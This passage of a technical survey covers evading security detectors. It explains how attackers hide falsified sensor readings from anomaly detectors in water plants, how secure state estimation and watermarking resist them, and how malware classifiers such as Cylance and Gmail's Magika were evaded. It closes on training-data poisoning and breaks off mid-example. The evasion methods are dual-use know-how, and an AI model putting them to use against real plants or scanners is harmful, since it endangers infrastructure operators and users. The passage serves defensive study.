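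The researchers then tried to hide the same attacks in three ways. In the first, called replay, the attacker substituted readings from the same hour on an earlier day. In the second, the attacker knew the detector completely and adjusted the readings until the alarm stopped. In the third, the attacker knew only that the detector used deep learning, and trained a separate autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table shows the detection rate for each method when the attacker controls every reading and when the attacker controls only those that pass through a single plant controller.

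| Dataset and readings controlled | No concealment | Replay | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker knows only normal readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL, one controller | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI, all | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI, one controller | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

The earlier 95% figure for replay comes from one set of BATADAL tests, in which replay raised extra alarms until it covered 40 of the 43 readings. It doesn't hold in general. In WADI, replaying as few as three readings could lower the detection rate, and in BATADAL, replay through one controller cut the rate from 60% to 36%. The effect of replay evidently depends on which sensors an attacker controls as well as how many.

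Attacks that preserved the plant's correlations worked better when the attacker altered only a few sensors. On WADI, the attacker who knew the detector reduced the detection rate to 12% by altering 4 of the 82 readings. The attack based only on normal readings also worked against two other types of detector on BATADAL, a recurrent network (an LSTM) and a convolutional network. All three detectors had presumably learned much the same regularities from the same plant, so each classified readings that fit those regularities as normal.

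Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks live on the WADI plant. The detector caught four of five manipulations when they were not hidden, but none when either of the two new attacks hid them. The attacker in this trial controlled every reading, and the researchers simulated substituting the values instead of breaking into the network.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) set the attacker the harder task of avoiding any alarm throughout an attack while altering as few sensors as possible. They used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in which researchers had staged 36 attacks (they counted 34, because two pairs ran back to back). Their detector was an LSTM that predicted each sensor's next reading and added up the errors over ten time steps.

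| | 12 sensors | 26 sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, of 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Detected attacks then hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Average number altered | 2.87 | 3.74 |

Replay required altering an average of 10.26 of the 26 sensors and actuators, and it failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could alter only the 12 sensors and the pump and valve states stayed visible, replay hid only two attacks.

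In one case, an attack meant to empty a tank raised alarms on four sensors, and the researchers silenced all four alarms by altering a single level sensor. The detector predicts each reading from the recent readings of all the sensors, so the false level also brought its predictions for the other three close to their actual readings. The attacker could suppress alarms on sensors they hadn't compromised by using the same correlations that often expose a replayed value.

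The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and an almost perfect forecast of the plant's behaviour. Only the random noise in the sensors was unknown, and it caused all three failures. To see how much the exact model mattered, Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector of the same design. 18 of the 23 successful attacks on sensors, and 15 of the 27 on sensors and actuators, also worked against the second detector without any changes.

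### When the controller receives the same false readings

The Erba and Zizzo studies both assumed that the false readings reached only the detector, while the plant's controllers still received the true ones. If the detector and controllers share their data, the attacker's task is harder, because a false reading has to look normal to the detector and also make the controllers do what the attacker wants. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study with this restriction, which found no effective attack even when the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and perfect knowledge of the plant's future states.

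An attacker can easily deceive a controller when no detector compares its readings with others. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a false level reading that keeps a pump running until the tank is empty, which may burn out the pump. A detector that also checks the flow out of the tank could catch this, unless the attacker falsifies the flow reading as well.

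In a covert attack, the attacker sits between the plant and its controller, changes the commands, and removes the expected effect of those changes from the sensor readings. Suppose the attacker lowers the level in a tank by 10 centimetres. If their model of the plant predicts a fall of only 9 centimetres, they add only 9 back to the reading, and the reported level still drops by 1.

That remaining error can reveal the attack. In simulations of a water-treatment plant, *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) varied the strength of such an attack and the error in the attacker's model. The change was hard to see by eye in the corrected readings. But PASAD, a detector that looks for changes in the structure of a signal over time, crossed its alarm threshold soon after an attack that used an imperfect model. Noisier sensors would probably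 have hidden more of the attacker's mistakes.

### How much a better model helps

Newer detectors use more knowledge of the plant. *ISTGPT* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to turn technical documents, diagrams and operating data into a graph of which sensors and actuators affect which others. A neural network then learns normal behaviour over that graph. On SWaT and WADI, ISTGPT reached an average F1 score (which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct) of 91.7%, compared with 89.1% for the best of 12 other methods.

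But Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks detailed knowledge of the plant and offsets its readings by some margin. Their results are evidence that a richer model catches more of these crude falsifications. Their threat model excludes an intruder who stole the same documents and could build a similar graph.

Each piece of knowledge about a plant adds a condition that false readings must satisfy. In the three-meter grid, suppose the operators know from another source that $x_1 + x_2 = 8$. Changing the state from (5, 3) to (6, 3) no longer works because the sum would be 9, but changing it to (6, 2), with readings of (6, 2, 4), still works. The attacker now has to alter all three meters instead of two, and can raise $x_1$ only by lowering $x_2$ by the same amount.

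If a model places $q$ independent linear conditions on $n$ state variables, the errors that escape detection form a space of $n - q$ dimensions. Every error is detectable only when $q = n$, but then the model alone determines the state and the operators wouldn't need meters. A real plant has to move among many normal states as demand changes and tanks fill, and its detector must accept all of them. An attacker who controls enough sensors can therefore report a normal state that the plant isn't in, because checking the readings against each other shows only that the reported state is possible.

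A defender who knows how the plant changes over time can also restrict the attacker. If $x_1$ can't change by more than 0.1 a minute, an error of 1 takes at least ten minutes to introduce, which gives operators time to notice some other sign of trouble. Knowing which states are common also helps. Liu and colleagues mention a method by Kosut and colleagues that compares the estimate with the grid's likely states, so a consistent but unusual state can still raise suspicion. These conditions can't rule out every attack, but they are useful because they may leave the attacker with mostly harmless errors.

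A condition is useful only if it holds reliably in normal operation. Zizzo and colleagues found that several sensors in SWaT, especially those measuring chemical properties such as the water's conductivity, behaved differently during the four days that included attacks than in the seven days of training data, even when no attack was under way. To avoid constant false alarms, they left the chemical sensors out of the detector. An attacker could therefore have set those readings to anything without changing the detector's output.

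## How many sensors must stay honest

How many sensors must stay honest depends on whether the defender wants to detect that some readings are false, identify the sensors responsible, or recover the true state. An honest sensor is one whose readings the attacker hasn't altered.

Suppose three perfectly accurate thermometers measure a tank at 20°C. If an attacker makes one of them read 35, the other two still agree on 20, and a majority vote achieves all three aims. If the attacker makes two of them read 35, the vote picks 35. Operators can see that the third thermometer disagrees, but they can't tell which reading is right, because they would see the same three readings if the tank really were at 35 and the attacker had changed only one. Majority voting resolves the disagreement by assuming that at most one thermometer is compromised. If the attacker makes all three read 35, comparing them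 doesn't reveal the attack.

### The condition for recovering the state

Most plants have sensors that measure different things, so counting votes isn't enough. A state is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over time determine it. For example, a tank's level gauge makes both the level and its rate of change observable, because successive readings give the rate. A flow meter shows only the rate.

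For a linear system without noise, the state $x$ and the readings $y$ follow

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)$$

where $A$ describes how the plant changes, $C$ describes what the sensors measure, and $a(t)$ contains the false amounts that the attacker adds. The entries of $a(t)$ for honest sensors are zero. The defender can always recover the exact state with up to $k$ attacked sensors if, and only if, the state stays observable after removing any $2k$ sensors.

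The number is $2k$ rather than $k$ because two states could both explain the readings, each with a different set of up to $k$ compromised sensors. Together, the two sets contain at most $2k$ sensors, and the readings from all the other sensors fit both states. If those other sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they aren't, an attacker can make half of the sensors in the two sets fit one state and half fit the other, and the defender can't tell which state is correct.

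Detection is easier. It requires only that the state stay observable after removing any $k$ sensors, because an attack can stay hidden only if the honest sensors' readings also fit a false state.

An honest majority of sensors is not always enough to identify the compromised one. For example, a tank has two level gauges and three flow meters, and the net flow into it is constant. If an attacker adds a metre to one gauge's readings, the other four sensors are still honest and the gauges disagree. But both gauges show the level changing at the same rate, so the flow measurements cannot be used to tell which gauge is right.

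*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) explains the condition through error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a message after some of its symbols change in transit. The plant's state is the message, and each sensor's readings over a period are one symbol. If the state stays observable after removing any $\theta$ sensors, but not always after removing $\theta + 1$, any two different states differ in at least $\theta + 1$ symbols. The defender can therefore detect attacks on up to $\theta$ sensors and correct for attacks on up to $\theta/2$, rounded down.

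In one example, two states produce the same reading at the first of five sensors and different readings at the other four. An attacker who controls two sensors can produce a set of readings that fits both states equally well. Either the first state is true and the readings from sensors 4 and 5 are false, or the second is true and the readings from sensors 2 and 3 are false.

The table applies the rule to this example and several others. The last row uses an example from *Linear system security* (2017), in which an attacker must compromise at least five of seven sensors to hide an attack but only three to prevent recovery.

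| System | Sensors | Always observable after removing | Attacked sensors always detected | Attacked sensors always corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three thermometers | 3 | 2 | up to 2 | 1 |
| Three-meter grid from the previous section | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two level gauges, three flow meters | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five-sensor example | 5 | 3 | up to 3 | 1 |
| Seven-sensor example | 7 | 4 | up to 4 | up to 2 |

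Recovering the state is worth the extra sensors because the plant can then keep running, whereas detection alone leaves operators to decide whether to shut it down. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), by Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, shows that a standard controller can keep the plant stable when it uses an attack-resistant estimate of the state.

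### What noise changes

Real thermometers in the same tank might read 20.1, 19.8 and 20.4, so a disagreement no longer proves an attack. Mishra and colleagues therefore test groups of sensors over time. If at most $k$ of the $p$ sensors are attacked, their method tries groups of $p-k$ sensors. For each group, a Kalman filter estimates the state by combining the plant model's prediction with the new readings. The method then checks whether the group's residuals, averaged over a long period, are about as large as noise alone would make them, and uses a group that passes.

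The chosen group may still contain attacked sensors. But at least $p-2k$ of its members are honest, and if false readings pulled the estimate far from the truth, the honest sensors' residuals would grow and the group would fail the check. The method therefore limits the error in the estimate without necessarily identifying the attacked sensors. Over a long enough period, the average squared error will almost certainly be at most slightly above the worst that losing $k$ sensors could cause. No method can guarantee much better, because an attacker can always make $k$ sensors report only zeros.

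This guarantee holds only if the linear model is accurate, the noise has a known normal distribution, and the set of attacked sensors stays the same. The attacker also has time to act before the averages settle. In one simulation, Mishra and colleagues attacked two of five sensors. Of the ten possible groups of three, only the group of honest sensors passed the test. However, the false signals were random, which made them easier to catch than carefully chosen ones.

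The number of sensor groups to search also grows quickly. There are 3,003 groups with 15 sensors and five attacked, and about 30 million with 30 sensors and ten attacked. Mishra and colleagues used a logic solver to rule out many groups at once, which made the search about ten times faster with 15 sensors.

### Two methods that go beyond half

Recovering the state requires that fewer than half of the sensors be attacked, even if every sensor can observe the whole state on its own. In *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023) avoid this limit by computing a set of possible states instead of a single answer. The set always contains the true state, even if only one sensor is honest.

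At each step, the method uses the previous set and the plant model to calculate which states are now possible. It then finds which of these states fit each sensor's reading, allowing for noise. Next it takes groups of sensors small enough that at least one group must be entirely honest, and for each group keeps the states that fit every member's reading. The final answer combines the results from all the groups.

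In their example, three sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 4, each with an error of at most 0.1, and the model allows anything from −20 to 20. The attacker lowers two of the readings by about 10. The method returns two separate ranges, −6.12 to −5.90 and 3.83 to 4.03, and the data do not determine which is right.

This answer can still be useful. If the plant is safe anywhere between −10 and 10, the operators can carry on. If values below −5 are dangerous, they have to treat the danger as real, so an attacker who controls two sensors could force an unnecessary shutdown. Falsifying the readings by a larger amount would be less effective here, because the method discards any reading that doesn't fit the range from −20 to 20.

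The defender also has to decide in advance how many attacked sensors to allow for. If the attacker alters only one of the three, a defender who has allowed for one gets a single range, 3.88 to 4.03, while a defender who has allowed for two still gets two ranges from the same readings.

Niazi and colleagues' other assumptions are demanding. The defender must know firm limits on the noise and on the initial state. To tolerate attacks on all but one sensor, each sensor must be able to observe the whole state on its own. In their simulation of a three-storey building during an earthquake, the sensor on each floor met this requirement in theory, but was so close to failing it that the researchers relied on pairs of sensors and allowed only one attacked sensor at a time. A clever attack may also make the number of separate ranges grow exponentially, although merging overlapping ranges helps.

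Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, makes the stronger claim that a defender can recover one exact state even when half or more of the sensors are attacked. The paper assumes no noise and a fixed but unknown set of $s$ attacked sensors. It requires the system to stay observable after the removal of any $s$ sensors, which is a weaker condition than staying observable after the removal of any $2s$.

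Suppose an attacker controls two of four thermometers, and the two honest ones read 20. If the attacked ones read 30 and 35, choosing the most common reading gives the true temperature. But the attacker can create a tie by making both read 30.

Liu's first method extends this idea to other linear systems by calculating the state from many small groups of sensors and looking for a result that recurs. In a simulation with four of six sensors attacked, two of the six calculations gave the true state and the other four each gave a different answer. But the false signals were unrelated, as two were nearly constant offsets and two were waves. The second method discards any candidate state that doesn't follow the plant's equations from one step to the next.

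An attacker who knows the plant can defeat both methods by choosing a false starting state and making each attacked sensor report what it would have measured if the plant had started there. These readings fit the plant's equations exactly. If at least half of the sensors are attacked, at least as many sensors support the false state as the true one.

Liu acknowledges that coordinated false readings can prevent recovery, but considers such an attack very hard because the attacker must know the relevant matrices, solve for the false values and inject them at the right times. This argument is reasonable for an intruder who knows little about the plant, but much less convincing for attackers like those in the previous section, who had a model of the plant or could learn one from old readings.

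The argument for $2k$ still holds when the set of attacked sensors doesn't change, because the defender doesn't know which set it is, and two explanations of the readings can assume that different sensors were attacked. The paper's further objection, that a fixed set makes the older condition too strict, therefore fails. Liu's methods may help against uncoordinated attacks, but they don't change the limit for an attacker who can choose any false readings.

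### Which sensors to protect first

A defender can make some sensors harder to reach or check them against an independent instrument, so counting attacked sensors as if all were equally easy to compromise leaves out real differences between them. In the three-meter grid, if only the first meter is protected, an attacker can still stay hidden by raising the second reading and lowering the third by the same amount. Protecting any two meters rules out every perfectly hidden attack.

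It is harder to choose when a learned detector checks the sources and another learned model uses them to make a decision. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, rank groups of sources by how little evidence an attacker would leave for a given amount of harm. If $b$ is a small set of changes to the sources in group $M$, $J_M b$ is the resulting change in the detector's residual, and $u_M^T b$ is the change in the decision, their score is

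$$\Gamma_M = \min_{u_M^T b = 1} \|J_M b\|$$

with the residuals scaled to comparable units. A score of zero means that the attacker can change the decision without moving the residual at all, at least for small changes. Suppose one unit of change in source A moves the residual by 1, and one unit in source B moves it by 0.01. If two decisions each depend on only one of these sources, and equally strongly, an attack on the decision that uses B leaves a hundredth of the evidence.

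Chebolu and colleagues tested the score on a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels and four models that judged the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. One detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to single channels, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. But across groups of one to four channels, the detector had a harmful blind spot in 64.7% of the combinations of group and decision. It reduced 85 measured features to eight numbers, and a version that kept all 85 had no such blind spots.

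The ranking also depends on which decision the defender cares about. With the same detector, the score for one pair of sensors (temperature and vibration) was over 400 times lower for the accumulator than for the cooler.

The researchers then used the score to decide which cases to check first. They counted a failure as found if an attack made a faulty component look healthier than it was and raised no alarm. The table shows the median number of failures found across five ways of dividing the data.

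| Order of checks | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Closeness to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Size of the effect on the decision alone | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Chebolu and colleagues' score | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The score was clearly better than random order, but hardly better than ranking by the effect on the decision and ignoring the detector. A defender who only wants a list of sources to check could use the simpler ranking. The fuller score is more useful for choosing a new check, since it shows where the detector is weak. In a test on crop-yield data with five sources, six of the 31 possible groups of sources had harmful blind spots. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced that number to two, and adding another on acreage reduced it to zero.

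The score describes small changes around one operating state. Across all the states and attacks on the hydraulic rig, it had almost no correlation with actual harm (−0.075), so it can't give the probability of a successful attack. It also doesn't account for how easily an intruder could reach each source, or for one intrusion compromising a controller that several sensors share.

### Physical watermarking

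None of the counting rules helps if the attacker controls every sensor, as Stuxnet did for part of its attack. Mo and Sinopoli, who studied replay attacks in 2009, proposed physical watermarking as a defence for this case. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to all its commands. This turns the unpredictable pump change described earlier into a continuous test.

Suppose a pump normally delivers 100 litres a second, and the controller adds a random amount $\Delta_t$ with variance $q$. The sensor reads $y_t = 100 + \Delta_t + v_t$, where the noise $v_t$ has variance 1. The controller knows $\Delta_t$, so in normal operation its residual is just the noise:

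$$r_t = y_t - 100 - \Delta_t = v_t$$

During a replay, the reading contains an old signal $\Delta'_t$ and old noise $v'_t$. The residual becomes

$$r_t = v'_t + \Delta'_t - \Delta_t$$

and its variance rises from 1 to $1 + 2q$. Without the watermark, $q$ is zero and the variance doesn't change, so a test of the residuals would catch replays no more often than it raised false alarms.

If the secret signal has a standard deviation of 0.5 litres a second, the variance rises to 1.5. A test on 100 readings with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 74% of replays. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the same test would need about 1,250 readings to catch the same share. A test that checks for the secret signal itself would need fewer readings, but would still take longer with a weaker signal.

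With a watermark, the pump never runs quite as the operators want. Engineers often measure control performance by the average squared deviation from the target plus the effort spent on control. For a linear plant, a watermark increases this sum in proportion to its variance $q$. Halving the size of the signal therefore cuts the increase to a quarter, but gives an attacker more time before the alarm. Some processes can't tolerate even small random changes, and very slow ones may barely respond to them.

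The watermark fails if the attacker can learn the secret signal in time. An attacker who reads the commands sent to the pump and has a good model of the plant can calculate the expected response and add it to the false readings, as in the covert attacks described earlier. Even a model whose predicted response is off by 10% would leave a residual variance of only 1.0025 in the example with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who compromises the software that generates or checks the signal doesn't need a model.

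Watermarking also adds little protection when the attacker changes live readings instead of replacing them. If the attacker adds a fixed amount to every reading, the reported values are wrong but still contain the response to the watermark's secret signal.

A watermark test would probably have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop of recorded pressures, because the recording couldn't have responded to new commands. But the malware ran on the controllers, so if they had also generated and checked the secret signal, the attackers could have read it or disabled the check. The test would have needed separate equipment with its own connections to a valve and a pressure sensor.

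## Genuine inputs chosen to be misclassified

Watermarks and sensor comparisons check for falsified readings. They don't help against evasion, in which the readings are genuine but the model misclassifies them.

Padding a malicious program with harmless text is evasion, not falsification, because the text really is in the file and the classifier reads it correctly. The input would be falsified if a compromised operating system gave the classifier a different file to read. Similarly, an intruder who uses a stolen password at 10 a.m. to blend in with the staff leaves a true log entry, while one who logs in at 3 a.m. and changes the server's clock leaves a false one. Protecting the clock would expose the 3 a.m. login, but catching the 10 a.m. login requires other evidence, such as what the account did next.

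### How harmless content changes a score

Suppose a classifier checks each program for four features and adds up their weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Encrypts many files | +3 |
| Contacts an unfamiliar server | +2 |
| Runs without a window | +1.5 |
| Contains text from a well-known product | −3 |

The detector flags any program that scores 4 or more. Malware with the first three features scores 6.5. If its author adds text from the well-known product, the score falls to 3.5 and the program passes, although it still does everything it did before.

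In general, let $s$ be a program's score, $w_i$ the weight of feature $i$, and $A$ the set of absent features that the attacker can add. The lowest score the attacker can reach is

$$s_{\min} = s + \sum_{i \in A} \min(w_i, 0)$$

and the classifier withstands every such addition only if $s_{\min}$ is at least the threshold. No single weight has to be large. A hundred features with weights of −0.03 also lower the score by 3, and real classifiers often use thousands of features. A neural network doesn't simply add up weights, but an attacker can still look for changes that lower its score.

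### What the attacker has to preserve

Much of the research on evasion began with image recognition, where the altered picture usually has to look the same to a person. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that people decide what a picture shows, whereas a file is malicious if it does something malicious, whatever it looks like. A thousand changed bytes may be no more noticeable than ten, especially in a part of the file that never appears on screen.

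The attacker's file still has to work after it is changed. An image can survive a small change to almost any pixel, whereas one wrong byte may stop a program from running. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a further obstacle, the inverse mapping problem. Detectors usually reduce a program to a list of features, and a change to that list may not correspond to any change an attacker could make to the program. An attacker can add a feature by adding code, but removing one may require removing the code that does the damage.

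Intruders on a network face similar limits when they try to look normal. Keeping to office hours leaves them inactive for most of the day, and stealing files slowly gives people more time to notice.

### The Cylance bypass

The 2019 case of Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network, closely resembles the four-feature example. Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, found that the product treated text from a video game as strong evidence that a file was harmless. Adding some of that text to known malware often changed the verdict. According to SC Media, the bias arose because Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's programs, perhaps to avoid false alarms.

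Skylight tested 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports a success rate of over 83%, while TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's figure of close to 90%. The vendor measured 50% in internal tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from a US group that tracks software flaws. An attacker would need little effort even at the lower rate, according to the notice.

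The vendor replied that the bypass was not universal, because it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. That is a fair point about the whole product, but the classifier was still defeated. Within three days of the disclosure, the vendor had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

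The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the known attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed others. It based this view mainly on image recognition research. At the time, it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made evasion harder.

### Evidence from newer malware detectors

Later studies suggest that file structure offers fairly weak protection. McFadden and colleagues tested seven types of Android malware detector, using a dataset of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. Their simulated attacker could add pieces of code from harmless apps but couldn't remove anything. It learned which additions to make by attacking a substitute detector trained on different data. It then had 20 attempts per app against the real target, which returned only "malicious" or "harmless".

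The attack succeeded against 96.6% of apps when the substitute and the target were the same type, and took 3.6 attempts on average. Across all 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, including many poor matches, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. Even random choices from the same collection of code succeeded 59.4% of the time, which means that much of the attack's success has little to do with the attacker's skill.

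The researchers calculated how each addition would change the features the detectors used, and tested the detectors on the changed features. The detectors examined an app's code and permissions without running it, so a defence that also watched the app run might have caught some of the successful evasions. On the other hand, the tests excluded any malware that at least one detector had already missed in its original form.

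A detector can also look robust because the attack used to test it is weak. DRMD, one of the seven detectors, let through 25.2% of apps altered by the strongest earlier Android attack in the comparison, but 90.2% of those altered by the new attack.

Nasr and colleagues studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right specialised malware scanner. Magika examined only 1,536 bytes of each file. The researchers could mislead it in 90% of cases by changing at most 13 bytes, and the altered files still worked in all seven formats they tried. A misidentified file might then go to a scanner that wasn't designed to find malware in files of its type.

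With Gmail's permission, researchers sent a malicious PDF between two of their own accounts to show that a file chosen to be misclassified could defeat the whole system. The demonstration depended on a PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed and a file name that didn't reveal its type. It shows that the attack was possible, but gives no success rate for Gmail as a whole.

The attack was easy partly because Google had published the exact model it was using. Keeping a retrained version secret would have helped only a little. Ten-byte changes designed to fool one substitute model also fooled another 35% of the time, and an attacker who trained more substitutes could do much better. Google has since deployed a stronger defence. A well-resourced attacker had to alter 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

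### A learned attacker on an industrial network

In the timing attacks described earlier, the researchers edited recorded traffic. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) instead tested a learned attacker on physical equipment. Industrial Siemens hardware controlled their test plant, which pumped liquids from two reservoirs into a mixing tank. The attacker already had access to the control network and could delay messages on it. It aimed to wear out the equipment and spoil the mixture without setting off an alarm.

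The attacker consisted of two programs that learned by trial and error, first in simulation. One chose when to act and how long to delay messages, and the other chose which messages to delay. Both earned rewards for disrupting the plant and for avoiding detection. Over 100 runs, the cautious version of the attack put the process an average of 3% off its target settings, and a more aggressive version put it 9% off.

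Delaying a valve command is evasion, as in the earlier timing attacks, because the detector still logs the true arrival time. But delaying a tank-level reading falsifies an input, since the value may be out of date by the time the controller receives it.

Pasikhani and colleagues tested five neural-network detectors. Detection rates against random delays were between 84% and 99%. The table shows the range of detection rates across the five detectors for the cautious learned attack, before and after adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers add correctly labelled evasive examples to a detector's training data.

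| What the attacker knows about the detector | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69–70% | 68–71% |
| Some details | 28–37% | 43–50% |
| Everything, including its features | 0.05–0.1% | 5–7% |

The 70% in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because only about 51% of the alarms were correct. If half of the test periods contained attacks, the detector would also have flagged about 68% of the normal periods, making it barely better than guessing. Adversarial training raised the share of correct alarms to about 60%. On the same assumption, the detector would still have flagged roughly 50% of the normal periods, which is far too many for a working plant.

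Combining several detectors with adversarial training and a detector that itself learned by trial and error gave the highest average detection rate across the attacks, 52%. The study didn't test detectors that check fixed physical rules or measure the equipment independently. It suggests that the attack would be harder to hide in machinery with very tight timing, where a delay of a few milliseconds could be noticeable.

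### How far adversarial training carries over

Adversarial training changes what the developer asks the model to minimise. Ordinary training looks for settings $\phi$ that give a low average error on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L(f_{\phi}(x'), y)\right]$$

where $f_\phi$ is the detector, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ measures the error, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker could produce. The developer can't usually find the worst altered version, so an attack program generates some bad ones, the model trains on them, and the process repeats.

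This can work well when $\Delta(x)$ matches what attackers do. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against their own attack for 15 rounds, which cut the success rates of that attack and an older one to below 17%, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. Training against the older attack instead left detectors more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also weakened when the attacker could add kinds of code that the training hadn't included. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that training on correctly labelled evasive Windows programs made classifiers harder to evade, though many programs in its collection fooled only the weaker classifiers.

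*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors against two attacks. PGD slightly changes the numbers that represent a program, while MalGuise searches for changes to the program itself. Detectors trained against MalGuise became better at resisting it, but PGD still defeated them 100% of the time. Training against PGD didn't reliably help against MalGuise either. Real attackers need working programs, so the failure against MalGuise matters more in practice.

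Test results can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Hoffman cites a 2020 study that defeated 13 defences accepted at leading conferences, even though their designers had tested each one against repeated attacks.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Hoffman argues that making a detector robust often makes it less accurate, and that the two aims may fundamentally conflict. A model learns any pattern that helps it predict, including patterns an attacker can imitate. If the developer stops the model from using those patterns, it loses information that helped with ordinary cases.

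For example, the four-feature classifier gives a legitimate backup program that encrypts many files and runs without a window a score of only 1.5, because the program contains text from a well-known product. If the classifier's developer removes the text feature to stop attackers from exploiting it, the program scores 4.5 and sets off a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 5 prevents this false alarm but creates a different error.

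| Program | Original classifier, threshold 4 | Text feature removed, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with all three suspicious features | 6.5, flagged | 6.5, flagged |
| The same malware with added text | 3.5, passed | 6.5, flagged |
| Malware that never contacts a server | 4.5, flagged | 4.5, passed |
| Backup program | 1.5, passed | 4.5, passed |

The new classifier catches the disguised malware but misses a simpler kind that the original caught. Hoffman argues that in security, unlike in most uses of machine learning, both sides of this trade-off are attacks. A developer who hardens a detector against disguised malware traffic may make it worse at finding undisguised malware traffic.

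There is some direct evidence that adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on the Gmail model, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97%, and in some versions to below 90%. A loss of two percentage points would be serious for a service that handles billions of messages, and Google deployed a different defence. McFadden and colleagues also found an initial loss of performance on ordinary apps, but a slight gain later, as malware changed.

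This loss of accuracy on ordinary files isn't inevitable, however. Training rarely finds the detector that would be most accurate on those files for a given model and dataset, so evasive examples may help by teaching the model something new. *RoMA* (2025) reports better results on both unaltered and altered files, though its system attributes malware to its source rather than detecting it.

A developer can also accept lower accuracy in one model and compensate with others. Hoffman describes "monotonic" classifiers, which, like the second classifier in the table, learn only the signs that a file is malicious, so adding harmless content can't lower their scores. They are less accurate overall, but their developers know exactly which kind of evasion they resist. Microsoft's antivirus service was already running three of them alongside other models in 2021.

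Hoffman also notes that laboratory attacks on malware classifiers had rarely become practical threats, because the altered malware stopped working or another tool caught it. The Gmail demonstration slightly weakens this point, since the altered file still worked and got past the other checks. But the researchers had to choose the file carefully, and they acknowledge that real attackers have rarely used such methods because easier ones are usually available.

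Detectors also need regular retraining as malware changes, and this can undo earlier hardening. McFadden and colleagues found that retraining a hardened detector on new malware restored its accuracy but made it easier to evade. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update preserved both accuracy and resistance to evasion.

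## Corrupted training data, models and updates

Retraining keeps a detector current, but it gives an attacker a chance to change what the detector learns. An attacker can also tamper with the finished model, its settings or its updates.

| Target | Access the attacker needs | How long the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to add or relabel records in a dataset that the developers use | Until the developers retrain on clean data |
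| Feedback that a deployed detector learns from | A way to cause events that the detector accepts as normal | Until enough honest data outweighs it, or someone resets the detector |
| Stored model | Permission to change the model file, or control of the site it comes from | Until someone restores a clean copy |
| Thresholds and settings | Administrator rights on the machine or management console | Until someone notices, since a new model may keep the old settings |
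| Update channel | Control of an update server or of the vendor's release process | Until someone removes the update, which is harder if it blocks later ones |

The access can be easy to get. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives the examples of uploading a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle, hosting a fake copy of a genuine dataset, and bribing a company that labels data. For language-model systems, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists poisoning live data, for example through user feedback, separately from tampering with the model in use.

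### Moving the baseline a little at a time

Suppose a detector watches how many megabytes a computer sends each minute. It accepts any value up to 10 above its baseline $b$. After each accepted value $x$, it moves the baseline 10% of the way towards that value:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.1\,(x_t - b_t)$$

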